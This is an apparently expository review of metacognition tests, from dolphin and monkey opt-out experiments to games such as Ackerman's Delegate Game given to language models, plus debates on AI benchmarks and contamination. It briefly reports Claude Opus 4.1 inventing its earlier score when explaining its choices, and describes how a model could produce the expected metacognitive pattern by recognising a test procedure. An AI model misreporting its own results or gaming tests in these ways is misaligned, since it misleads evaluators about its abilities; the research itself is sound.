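Here α is a fraction that sets the step size. After many trials, *V* settles near the paddle's average reward. For a tone heard as 1,500 Hz, the "low" paddle has a strength close to 1. A tone heard as 2,090 Hz might be the high tone or a lower one, so the "high" and "low" paddles are each rewarded about half the time and have strengths near 0.5. If the third paddle has a strength of 0.7 because it leads to an easy trial, the program will press it for the 2,090 Hz tone and not for the 1,500 Hz one. The program therefore reproduces the dolphin's pattern without assessing its own hearing.

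Smith and colleagues published a model of this general kind in 2008, and others followed. Jonathon Crystal had interpreted his own experiments, in which rats declined difficult tests, as evidence of metacognition. He changed his mind after reading the 2008 paper, according to Beran's *Animal Metacognition* (2019), a review introducing a journal's special issue.

Smith and colleagues now dismiss the models as psychologically empty, because the models could also fit the behaviour of a person who was obviously reflecting on what they knew. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes a good fit as proof that the animal does not monitor itself. But if a table of past payoffs and a sense of uncertainty predict the same curve, the dolphin experiment isn't evidence for one over the other.

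### Hampton's four mechanisms

Hampton separates mechanisms that use public information from those that use private information. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you need privileged access to answer, because you have to search your memory and nobody else can do that for you. That access isn't necessary if you are a psychologist and a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. You can say yes without searching your memory, and your friend could have predicted your success about as well as you did.

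His 2009 review describes four mechanisms that could make an animal decline the right trials. Three of them do not require privileged access:

- **Environmental cues.** The animal responds to something in the stimulus or setting that goes with failure, such as a particular pitch or a long delay.
- **Behavioural cues.** The animal hesitates because it has no ready response, and it learns that hesitation goes with failure. An onlooker could see the hesitation too.
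- **Response competition.** The animal has the answer and decline options in front of it together. When no answer attracts it strongly, declining wins by default.
- **Introspection.** The animal responds to its own uncertainty or to the strength of its memory.

Introspection was possible in every experiment that Hampton examined. The experiments differed in which of the other explanations they left open.

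| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones (1995) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, density of dots (1997) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, lists of shapes (1998) | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys, tubes (2001, 2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys, declining memory tests (2001) | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
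| Monkeys, betting (2007) | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Rats, durations (2007) | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |

The experiment with lists of shapes shows why behavioural cues are hard to exclude. Monkeys saw four shapes, then had to either judge whether a further shape had been among them or decline the test. They remembered the middle shapes worst and declined tests of them more often than tests of the first and last shapes, although nothing on the screen showed a shape's position in the list. But one monkey, Baker, declined most often when the shape was not from the list, even though he was good at those trials. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on them. If he was, he may have been responding to his own slowness.

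Hampton's own 2001 experiment does best in this table. He was still tentative in concluding that the monkeys introspected, because he had ruled out only the alternatives he had thought of. He mentions another possibility, that the monkeys recognised from their posture or arousal whether they had been paying attention.

All three alternatives have counterparts in a language model. A question's surface features, such as its topic or length, are environmental cues. If the model has already written an answer, hedging words in it are a behavioural cue that any reader could use. And if the model must produce either an answer or the word "pass", it may produce "pass" simply because no single answer is very probable. An opt-out test that does not rule out these alternatives in an animal will not rule them out in a model either.

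### What the controls rule out

The simplest control removes the stimulus. On some of Hampton's trials in 2001, the monkeys saw no picture before the wait, and they declined the test that followed on the great majority of them. They can't have been avoiding a particular picture that had given them trouble before. Smith and colleagues point out that the wait was no longer than on comparable normal trials, so its length can't explain the difference either. However, an onlooker could also easily recognise a blank trial and would predict failure. The monkeys also sometimes accepted a test after a long wait and did well on it. This is better evidence for privileged access, because someone who knew only the length of the wait couldn't have picked out those trials.

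A critic could say that a faint memory is just another stimulus to which the animal has learned a response. Smith and colleagues objected in 2009 that this would turn even conscious human metacognition into stimulus control. Hampton is less concerned, since he sees no reason why private cues should follow different rules of learning from public ones. On his account, an animal could learn by association to decline a test when its memory is weak and still be monitoring its memory, because monitoring depends on the source of the cue, not on how the animal learned to use it.

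Transfer tests check whether an animal is relying on cues tied to particular stimuli. A monkey that has only learned to avoid certain dot patterns has no reason to bet low on a forgotten photograph. The betting monkeys passed this test, but they also took longer when they answered wrongly and when they went on to bet low. Slow answers tend to be wrong in most tasks, so a monkey that bets low after every slow answer would also pass.

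Delaying feedback helps test whether an animal declines trials because of past rewards. In a 2006 study, Smith and colleagues had two monkeys classify patterns as sparse or dense and withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials. The monkeys then received all their rewards together, followed by all their timeouts, so they couldn't link an outcome to a particular pattern. One monkey still made adaptive use of the uncertainty response, which let him decline a trial. He declined two levels of density equally often, although he was right on 95% of the trials he attempted at one level and only 24% at the other. An animal guided by past rewards should have declined the second level far more often.

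The monkey's score of 24% is well below chance for a task with two possible answers, so he was making the same mistake repeatedly. He seems to have put the boundary between sparse and dense in the wrong place and declined patterns near his own boundary. That fits a monkey who monitored his decisions, but he would have scored poorly on a measure of how well he separated right answers from wrong ones.

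Experimenters can avoid response competition by letting the animal decline before the test appears or bet after it has answered. Declining early also removes most behavioural cues, because the animal hasn't yet had a chance to hesitate over the options. The tubes task can't easily separate looking from choosing, so experimenters have varied the food instead. If animals look only because no tube is attractive enough to choose, better food should make them choose sooner and look less. Apes and macaques did not show this pattern, and apes made more unnecessary looks when the food was better. Subias and colleagues remain cautious, because animals may enjoy the sight of good food for its own sake.

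In more recent experiments, researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, and the animals' confidence judgments got worse while their accuracy on the main task stayed the same. In one of these studies, from 2022, the monkeys used their own reaction times as a cue only while the region was disrupted. The betting experiment could not rule out that monkeys relied on this cue. The 2022 result suggests that intact monkeys had something better to go on, which their behaviour alone would not have shown.

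### Risk, curiosity and knowing that one doesn't know

Peter Carruthers raises an objection that these controls do not answer. He and David Williams accept that animals make flexible decisions under executive control, and they don't claim that association explains the data. As Beran summarises their 2019 paper, they think the animals are making first-order judgments, which are about the world and not the animal's own mind. A monkey that declines a test may be judging that the test is risky, much as a person judges that a stream is too wide to jump. An ape that looks into a tube may simply be curious. Ignorance can cause curiosity without the ape representing itself as ignorant, just as an animal can be hungry without thinking about its hunger.

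Carruthers and Williams support this reading with a study of people. Autistic participants did as well as others on an uncertainty-monitoring task like the ones given to animals, but worse when they had to state their confidence. Performance on the two tasks had little or no relation. Stated confidence was related to the ability to work out what other people are thinking, which fits the theory that people use the same resources to understand themselves and others.

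The finding is evidence against treating animal and human tests as interchangeable, because the two didn't measure the same ability even in people. But it doesn't show that only the verbal task measures metacognition. Proust holds that animals and young children have a procedural form of metacognition, in which they seek information and reliably monitor how well they are doing without representing their mental states as mental states. The autism study is also consistent with this view, since a person could have difficulty with one form of metacognition and not the other.

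Hampton (2019) also cites evidence that giving monkeys a second task to hold in mind harmed their metacognitive judgments more than the judgments they were rating their confidence in. This suggests that the two are substantially distinct processes. But estimating risk may also need working memory, so Carruthers can accept the result.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants its model to decline questions it would get wrong only needs a good estimate of the risk of error. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has access to its own state has to rule out the possibility that the estimate comes entirely from the question.

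### The capuchins

A 2009 experiment with capuchin monkeys shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. The capuchins had to classify patterns of dots by density. In one version, a middle response earned a reward when the density was intermediate, and they readily learned to use it. In another, the middle response meant "uncertain" and earned nothing, and they rarely used it, even when errors brought penalties. Rhesus monkeys do decline the hard trials in similar tasks, so the result looked like a difference between species.

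The payoffs in opt-out tests suggest another explanation. With two possible answers, even a blind guess is right half the time, so declining for no reward is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error outweighs the reward for a correct answer. A capuchin that wants the food and doesn't much mind a timeout should therefore never decline, however well it monitors itself. With six possible answers, a blind guess is right one time in six, so declining can be worthwhile once the penalty exceeds a fifth of the reward.

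Changes of this kind altered the results, but not by much. When experimenters made lucky guesses less likely, capuchins used the uncertainty response somewhat sensibly, but less skillfully than macaques. When a 2016 study changed the rewards, capuchins used the response more on trials they were likely to fail, but still rarely. Subias and colleagues think the capuchins' tolerance of risk supports the idea that the tests had underestimated them.

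Other methods gave equally mixed results. In one version of the tubes task, capuchins looked into transparent tubes, where they could already see the food, and into bent ones, where looking could never help. In another version, three of five looked significantly less often when they had seen where the food went. When experimenters made looking harder, great apes and macaques mainly cut out the looks they didn't need, while capuchins looked less whether they needed to or not. Capuchins did better in a 2020 test in which they answered on a computer and had to go to another room for any reward. Their movements before feedback suggested that they had some sense of whether they were right. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) conclude that capuchins seek information selectively, when they lack it, but not strategically,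 because they don't adapt the search to the kind of information they need.

Capuchins probably have some ability to monitor themselves, though it seems weaker or less flexible than that of macaques. A researcher who had only the 2009 experiment might have concluded that capuchins had none.

### Where the animal research stands

By 2019 the argument over associative learning had largely subsided. Beran describes a stronger consensus than ten years earlier that learned responses to external cues can't explain the results of many tests. The main dispute was now Carruthers's question of whether the remaining processes are first-order or metacognitive. Smith, Jackson and Church considered the question settled in favour of metacognition for some species. Crystal still wanted experimenters to test their results against the formal models before claiming metacognition. The evidence for rats and pigeons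 had also improved. Pigeons, for example, asked for more hints while learning a sequence than after practising it.

In a more recent review, Subias and colleagues similarly report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. They rate the evidence as strongest for chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus monkeys, which have succeeded in more than one kind of test with suitable controls. The evidence for capuchins remains unclear, and the only study of lemurs found no sign of the ability. Researchers still disagree about whether to call any of this metacognition.

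The review also questions the rule, used in much of the work, that an animal responding to an external cue isn't showing metacognition. People routinely use such cues to judge their own knowledge. In one experiment, monkeys bet differently on high-contrast and low-contrast pictures, although contrast didn't affect their accuracy. People make similar mistakes, and Subias and colleagues think these errors may be some of the best evidence that monkeys and people judge themselves in similar ways. Since no single test rules out every other explanation, they recommend giving the same species several tests, each chosen to rule out a different explanation.

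## Animal-style games given to language models

The most direct trial of animal methods on language models is a study that Ackerman published in September 2025 and later revised. He gave 17 models two text games that draw on animal research. A model does well by acting on information about what it knows, without ever having to describe that information.

He avoids self-reports because they may only repeat what people write, and because developers train models to give plausible and pleasing answers. When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices in one of the games, it sometimes made up its score from an earlier round, giving it as 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

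### The Delegate Game

The model first takes a baseline test in which it has to answer every question. The game then opens with a record of 50 other questions from the same set. For each one, the prompt shows the model's answer, but not whether it was right, and shows whether a teammate got the question right. The teammate is fictional, and the experimenter sets its accuracy. For each new question, the model can then answer or delegate to the teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

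Delegating serves the same purpose as the dolphin's third paddle. Under the opt-out rule given earlier, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and delegating scores the teammate's accuracy, *t*, on average. A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is higher than *t*. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate, so they were using the teammate's record.

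Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science questions with four options each and 500 short factual questions. He converted each set into the other's format, which made four sets. The models' average scores ranged from 30% to 75% on the multiple-choice sets and from 9% to 42% on the short-answer sets, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

The main score is the correlation between answering a question in the game and having got it right in the baseline test. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the model delegates exactly the questions it got wrong. Suppose a model got 100 of 200 questions right at baseline, and in the game it answers 100 and delegates the other 100. If it got 65 of the 100 answered questions right at baseline, the correlation is 0.3. The model has then delegated 65% of the questions it got wrong and 35% of those it got right, a withdraw delta of 30 points.

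An earlier way of scoring the game was misleading. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the project, first compared models' accuracy on the questions they chose to answer with their accuracy on the whole set. Eight of 11 models did better on the questions they chose in the multiple-choice science set, but only two did in the short factual set. The gap arose partly because some models delegated too much or too little, and partly because some answers changed between the baseline test and the game. When the report used a correlation instead, most models showed some ability on all four question sets.

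### Controlling for surface cues

A model might delegate long questions because long questions look hard. To allow for this, Ackerman used partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two things are related once their shared relation to a third has been removed. With one cue, the formula is

(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ*r*ᵧ) / √((1 − *r*ᵦ²)(1 − *r*ᵧ²)).

Here *r*ₐ is the correlation between answering and baseline correctness, *r*ᵦ is the correlation between answering and the cue, and *r*ᵧ is the correlation between correctness and the cue. Suppose the cue is shortness. If answering correlates 0.35 with correctness and 0.5 with shortness, and correctness correlates 0.4 with shortness, the partial correlation is about 0.19, so controlling for shortness removes almost half of the apparent self-knowledge.

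The study controlled for several cues at once. For both the science and the factual questions, these included question length and the share of characters that weren't letters. The study also controlled for the subject of each science question and how difficult people had rated it, and for the topic of each factual question and the kind of answer required. Where a model's provider released the probabilities of its output, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer, to catch cues that an experimenter wouldn't think to list.

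After these controls, the highest score for any model on any set was 0.3. Many models scored significantly above zero, but few did so on all four sets. More recent models tended to score higher. The models did no better on factual questions than on reasoning questions.

Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as baseline correctness did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with the model delegating more often on the kind of question it was better at. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on such questions.

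If the controls leave out a cue that the model uses, the score will be too high. But controlling for the model's estimate of what people know could make the score too low, because that estimate may itself depend on self-monitoring. For example, a model that can't find an answer may infer that few people could.

Baseline correctness is also a rough stand-in for confidence, because it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. On the multiple-choice sets, Ackerman could use a finer measure for the models with available probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

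*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A model that gives one option 70% and the other three 10% each has an entropy of 1.36 bits. If it gives each option 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. When the surface cues were controlled for, the correlation between baseline entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

A model can't read its output probabilities while it is still computing them. Ackerman therefore suggests that both the probabilities and the decision to delegate depend on some earlier internal signal. The correlation between entropy and delegation fits this account, but an unmeasured feature of the question could also raise both. The correlation also doesn't show second-order computation, in which a model represents its own processing. Singh and colleagues argue that behavioural evidence alone could never show this.

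### Gains for the team

The practical test is whether the team does better than either member would alone. Let *a* be the share of questions the model answers, *A* its accuracy on those and *D* the accuracy it would have had on the ones it delegates. If the teammate is equally accurate on every kind of question, the team's gains are

- *a*(*A* − *t*) over the teammate alone,
- (1 − *a*)(*t* − *D*) over the model alone.

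Both are positive only if *A* > *t* > *D*. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, *A* is 65% and *D* is 35%. With a teammate who is right half the time, the team scores 57.5%, while either member alone would score 50%. With a teammate who is right 75% of the time, the team scores 70%, but it would score 75% if the model delegated everything.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the better member of the team on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones. In most other cases, the team scored well below its better member.

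Some of these failures may have little to do with monitoring, a doubt the capuchins' failures also raised. Some models hardly delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect. OpenAI's models generally answered too often, GPT-5 most of all, while xAI's Grok 3 delegated too much. Ackerman suspects that these habits come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The correlation is less sensitive to them than team accuracy is, but a model that almost never delegates leaves few delegations to analyse.

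### What had to change

The Delegate Game departs from the animal tests in several ways.

| | Typical animal opt-out test | Delegate Game |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules | Many trials with rewards | Written instructions |
| Incentive | Food | An instruction to maximise the team's score |
| Value of declining | A lesser reward or an easy trial | The accuracy of a teammate |
| Trials without an opt-out | Different trials, mixed in at random | The same questions, in a separate test |

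A language model keeps no memory of the baseline test, so experimenters can give it the same question with and without the option to delegate. This is an advantage over animal experiments, where experimenters can only estimate how many of the declined trials the animal would have passed. The comparison is imperfect because, on questions the models chose to answer in the game, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time.

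The opening record also doesn't mark the model's own answers as right or wrong, so the model can't learn from it which kinds of question it gets wrong. That avoids part of the associative-learning dispute over animals, but the model may have learned the same thing in training. Ackerman accepts that developers may have taught some models which kinds of question they are bad at. He doubts that this explains everything, because models from several developers succeed, and they do as well on obscure facts that developers are unlikely to have prepared them for.

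Other animal tests need even more adaptation. The experiment with rats and odours measured confidence by how long a rat would wait for its reward. A language model loses nothing by waiting, so *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adapts this kind of task by having the model choose between committing to its answer and saying that it doesn't know. It also measures confidence separately, from output probabilities and verbal ratings, and tests whether this confidence predicts the choice.

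#### Comparison with simpler tests

Ackerman tested whether his game worked better than asking models directly. He showed models each question and had them rate their confidence that they would get it right, choosing from ranges that ran from under 5% to over 90%. Compared with decisions in the Delegate Game, these ratings were mostly more closely related to surface cues and less closely related to baseline entropy. This is good evidence for the animal approach, because the questions and models were the same and only the form of the response differed.

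Ackerman also tried the Pass Game, which is closer to the animal originals. It has no teammate, and the model can answer or pass. A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. The results were broadly similar to those of the Delegate Game, but decisions to pass depended more on how hard the model thought the question would be for people. The area under the curve for predicting decisions from that estimate was 0.07 higher in the Pass Game. For predicting them from entropy, it was 0.036 higher in the Delegate Game, though that difference could be due to chance. The teammate seems to help slightly, as he intended, by giving the model a view of difficulty that differs from the one it learned in training.

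The main game allows response competition because the model can answer or delegate in the same step. A further check addressed this with a decision-only version, in which the model sees the question and first says only whether it wants to answer. If it does, the question appears again. He chose models that had already done well in the main game, and most still showed the effect, but it was weaker. Response competition may therefore explain part of the original result. The check is also less strict than Hampton's test, in which monkeys had to decide before the answer options appeared.

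### The Second Chance Game

The other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman links it to experiments in which animals prepare for the future, for example by choosing a tool or storing food, but no animal test has quite this form.

He compares it to retaking an exam when you have forgotten your answers but have a sheet showing which ones were wrong. For each of those questions, you can notice which answer comes to mind and choose another. In the game, the model gets a question from the baseline test without its earlier answer. It is told that the answer was wrong, which may or may not be true, and asked for a different one. A model that can predict its earlier answer should avoid repeating it.

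Answers also change for no good reason when the wording of a prompt changes. In a neutral version, the prompt therefore says that the earlier response was "lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. If the model changes its answer at a rate *g* in the game and *n* in the neutral version, its score is

(*g* − *n*) / (1 − *n*).

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.375, while one that always changes its answer in the game scores 1. The best models in the study scored about half the maximum, and newer models generally did better.

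Ackerman tested three ways a model might change its answers without anticipating them. He could run all the tests on 12 versions of the models, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately.

- **Choosing at random.** The new answers would then be right only as often as chance predicts on questions the model had got wrong. Every model that changed its answers more than in the neutral version beat chance.
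- **Choosing an implausible option.** The model would then rarely pick the option it had rated second at baseline. But when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it picked that option 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones, according to *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*. With three other options, chance would be 33%. Three versions, from Google and DeepSeek, did not clearly pass this test.
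- **Adding noise.** The entropy of the answers would then be higher in the game than at baseline. It was higher for Grok 3 and Qwen 3, among others.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models that passed every test on both multiple-choice sets.

The noise test may be too strict. Suppose a model gives its four options probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, which have an entropy of about 1.02 bits. If it correctly rules out its first choice and keeps the others in proportion, the remaining three probabilities become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the entropy rises to 1.5 bits. Perfect self-prediction would therefore raise entropy here without any added noise. Ackerman agrees that a rise doesn't contradict self-prediction, so Grok 3 and Qwen 3 may have the ability too.

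A simpler explanation is that the model treats the news about "its" answer as you might treat news that a stranger had got a question wrong, by avoiding the most obvious answer and choosing the next most plausible. It would then change its answer, beat chance and favour its second choice without predicting anything about itself in particular. Attributing the wrong answer to someone else would test this. The possibility is serious because *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when frontier models predicted their own behaviour on particular test items, the predictions fitted smaller models about as well.

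A model's failure to change its answer is also ambiguous. Models changed their answers more often when they were unsure at baseline. Ackerman finds this unlike human behaviour, since people who are sure of their answer should know best which answer to avoid. But the feedback was sometimes false, and a person who is certain that seven times eight is 56 will doubt a marker who calls it wrong. A confident model may repeat its answer for a similar reason, even if it can predict that answer.

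He writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously reported self-modelling in language models without special training. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites some earlier evidence from Rudolf Laine and colleagues, who found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own responses to hypothetical prompts somewhat well.

### Newer tests and missing ones

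The newest model in Ackerman's study came out in August 2025. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of either game on models released in 2026. Ackerman's poster for the ICLR 2026 conference lists newer models and human baselines as future work. Scores rose with release date, so current models could well do better, but related experiments give reasons not to assume this.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. They derived the model's confidence on the first pass from its output probabilities. This confidence predicted abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant text, or any measured feature of the wording. When they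 altered the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, to raise its confidence, it abstained less. This supports Ackerman's suggestion of an internal signal.

GPT-4o nevertheless used that signal poorly. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, a withdraw delta of about 10 points. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this result. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt included a warning that some might not, so abstaining could mean "none of these" instead of "I don't know".

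Newer models also respond to statements of confidence that they didn't produce. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted a sentence such as "I do not feel confident in my answer" into a model's written reasoning, just before it chose between answering and calling a tool for help. Across nine open-weight models, a sentence of doubt typically raised the rate of delegation by about 21 percentage points compared with a sentence of confidence. These changes in delegation matched the model's need for help barely better than random changes would have. A model that reasons in writing may therefore base its decision to delegate on what the written reasoning says about its confidence. Researchers who gave such models the Delegate Game would need to control for this behavioural cue.

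Ackerman also tested no people on either game. He concludes that the models' abilities seem qualitatively different from those of people, partly because models have no advantage on factual questions. The expected human advantage on those questions is an intuition, and nobody knows whether a person would score above 0.3 on the Delegate Game.

A later study, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), uses another game and includes people. In it, 28 models and ten people read about characters who enter and leave a room while objects move between containers. In one task, the player has to name what is in a container and can ask a teammate first, but loses half a point for doing so. Asking makes sense only if the player was out of the room when the contents might have changed. People did well, but models that had to respond without written reasoning did little better than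 chance. With written reasoning, several recent models matched the people.

This task resembles the one in which apes looked into tubes if they hadn't seen where the food went. It tests whether a model can reason about its own ignorance. But success doesn't require privileged access, because the text includes who was in the room and when, so an outsider could also work out what the player doesn't know. The ten people, whom Ackerman recruited through online AI alignment groups, served only to show that the scenarios were clear and the tasks possible.

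## The case for benchmarks built for AI

Some researchers who want new tests for AI still want to measure it against human abilities. They complain that AI benchmarks cover those abilities poorly and that the questions may have appeared in models' training data. Others reject tests designed for people and want to determine from scratch which traits of AI systems are worth measuring.

### Google DeepMind's framework

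In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) still use human cognition as the standard for AI. They take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean matching the breadth of human cognition. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including metacognition, and report "large coverage gaps" in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

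These gaps are in AI benchmarks, not in psychology. Burnell and colleagues take most of their definitions of metacognitive abilities from psychology papers, including Fleming and Lau's. A researcher could therefore fill some of the gaps by using new questions in an existing psychology procedure.

Burnell and colleagues want each task to target a particular ability, and they say developers should keep the questions private and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores for people and machines. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tasks under the same conditions, and a system's result would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

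That percentage may be hard to interpret for metacognition. In the data Rahnev analysed, people's M-ratios on different days correlated at only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day. When scores are this unstable, their spread is about 1.5 times (1/√0.42) the spread of people's lasting abilities. If abilities follow a bell curve, a system one standard deviation above the average person should outperform 84% of people, but it would beat only about 74% of their noisy scores.

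The framework also defines abilities by what a system achieves, regardless of how it does so. A system could therefore score well by using surface cues, unless the tasks controlled for them.

### The hackathon

In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to build the missing benchmarks. One of its five tracks was for metacognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the best four overall. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the results were due on 1 June.

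In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, one of the winners, describes two joint entries. The one that won a prize tested executive functions, such as planning and switching strategy. For the metacognition track, zxsimon was interested in replacing stated confidence with bets, because a model might state its confidence accurately and then ignore it when making decisions.

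The payoffs determine how much a bet reveals. If a model can stake any amount *w* between 0 and 1, and wins or loses exactly that amount, its best policy is to stake everything when its chance of being right, *p*, is above one half and nothing when it is below. The bet then reveals only which side of one half *p* is on. Suppose instead that the model wins 2*w* − *w*² if it is right and loses *w*² if it is wrong. Its expected payoff is

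*p*(2*w* − *w*²) − (1 − *p*)*w*² = 2*pw* − *w*²,

which is largest when *w* = *p*. The best stake now equals the model's confidence. This only works if the model understands the payoffs and wants the highest average return, as in any opt-out test.

Monkeys were already betting on their answers in 2007, so betting is not a new paradigm. zxsimon had been reading about animal metacognition and an economic theory that infers what people want from what they buy.

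In the executive functions games, Claude Haiku spent five days of game time building a farm that it could no longer finish. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but decided it must finish what it had started and kept building. If the comment reflected real metacognitive monitoring, the model showed monitoring without control. But it could also have written the comment by rereading the record of the game, as any onlooker could.

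zxsimon doubts that scores on such games predict how a model will do in real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking human tests to success outside the laboratory, and AI benchmarks have little. A new benchmark may suit AI better in principle and still start with less evidence behind it than the test it replaces.

*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, shows another drawback of building a new test from scratch, which is that nobody can compare its scores with a withdraw delta or an M-ratio. The components of its score have names from Indian philosophy, such as "Pramana" and "Sakshi". It gave seven models 100 items each, in three independent runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, and Gemma 3 27B came last with 0.30. These are the entrant's own figures.

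### The argument against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it is a mistake to measure AI with human tests. They compare giving a language model a human psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

The argument for new benchmarks starts with how psychologists build tests. To build a personality test, they propose a small set of traits that would explain how people differ, then write statements that should reflect each trait. They collect answers from a sample of people, check statistically whether the answers group together as the theory predicts, and revise the statements until they do. The resulting scores are meaningful for people like those in the sample, such as English-speaking adults. A language model does not belong to that population,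 and the traits may not describe how models differ from one another.

An article in Communications of the ACM makes a similar point about exams. Designers keep the questions that separate able human candidates from weak ones. They drop questions that every candidate gets right, even if many models would have failed them.

Sühr and colleagues also show how easily a model can look human. On a common personality test with a five-point scale, the average scores in one human sample were between 2.89 and 3.66. Some statements are reverse-scored, so that a 4 counts as a 2. If half the statements for a trait are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything will average 3, which is within that range. Sühr and colleagues follow the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that a test supports a theory only if the theory could easily have failed it, and a comparison of average scores doesn't meet that standard.

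This argument is strong against questionnaires but weaker against tests in which the subject withdraws answers or places bets. The withdraw delta and meta-d' do not depend on a sample of people, because they compare a subject's withdrawals or bets with its own right and wrong answers. A model with no useful information about its errors would be expected to score zero, so it could fail the test. It is still unclear whether a positive score has the same cause in a model as in a person.

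Moritz Hardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues that benchmarks have driven progress by letting anyone compare methods, and that the rankings they produce often hold up on new data. Sühr and colleagues agree, but reply that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and that accuracy scores can change a lot when researchers rebuild a test with new items. A model that beats people on one task may lose to them on a similar one. If so, the percentage of people a system outperforms may depend heavily on which tasks the developers chose.

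Sühr and colleagues recommend the professional standards for educational and psychological testing as a model for AI, so they do not reject psychology's methods. Stanford HAI's *Smart enough to do math dumb enough to fail* describes a similar effort to build better AI benchmarks using psychometrics, the science of measuring hidden traits.

They also admit that nobody yet knows how to apply those methods to AI. Psychologists sample people from a population, but it isn't clear whether a model is more like a person or a population, since changing the prompt can make it answer like a different person. It also isn't clear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from the same few originals. Cacioli's 20 models also include several from the same families, so they don't provide as much independent evidence as 20 people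 would.

AI researchers can run experiments that psychologists can't. They can reorder the options in a question and retest the same model, or determine what a model learns by controlling its training.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains that a model may then answer correctly because it has seen similar questions, even if it lacks the general ability the benchmark is meant to test.

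On a metacognition test, contamination can also make a model appear to know when it is right. Suppose a model takes a keep-or-withdraw test with 100 questions and has memorised the answers to 40 of them. It gets all 40 right and keeps those answers. It gets half of the other 60 right and withdraws 20 of the 60 at random. On average, it withdraws 10 of its 30 wrong answers and 10 of its 70 right ones, so its withdraw delta is 19 points. On the 60 questions it hadn't seen, the delta is zero. The model can tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, but this won't help a user who asks it a new question.

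Fresh questions solve this problem, at least until they leak, but they don't remove what the model has learned about difficulty in general. Psychologists have published difficulty norms, such as Nelson and Narens's, and the internet is full of quizzes sorted by difficulty. A model could learn from such sources that people find obscure dates harder than capital cities, and withdraw its answers about dates even when the questions are new.

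Writing new questions doesn't disguise the test procedure either. Decades of papers describe how a metacognitive subject declines hard trials, bets low when unsure and gives lower confidence ratings to its wrong answers. A model that has learned this can produce the expected pattern whenever it recognises the procedure and has some idea which questions are hard. Even material that seems new can make the procedure recognisable. The "blickets" in Cacioli's battery are made-up objects, but the word comes from well-known experiments, first published in 2000, on how children learn about causes.

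However, a model can't identify which of its own answers are wrong just by learning a test's procedure, and researchers can remove other clues by matching questions for length, topic and how hard people find them. An existing test with new questions and these controls can therefore still provide good evidence. Prior knowledge is a much greater problem for questionnaires, where knowing what a metacognitive person would say is enough to score well.

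New tests designed for AI also lose their novelty once researchers publish them, because they can then enter the training data of the next generation of models. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that leaks would affect any conventional test, including the ones they propose. Contamination is therefore a reason to keep renewing tests, whether they were first designed for people, animals or machines.

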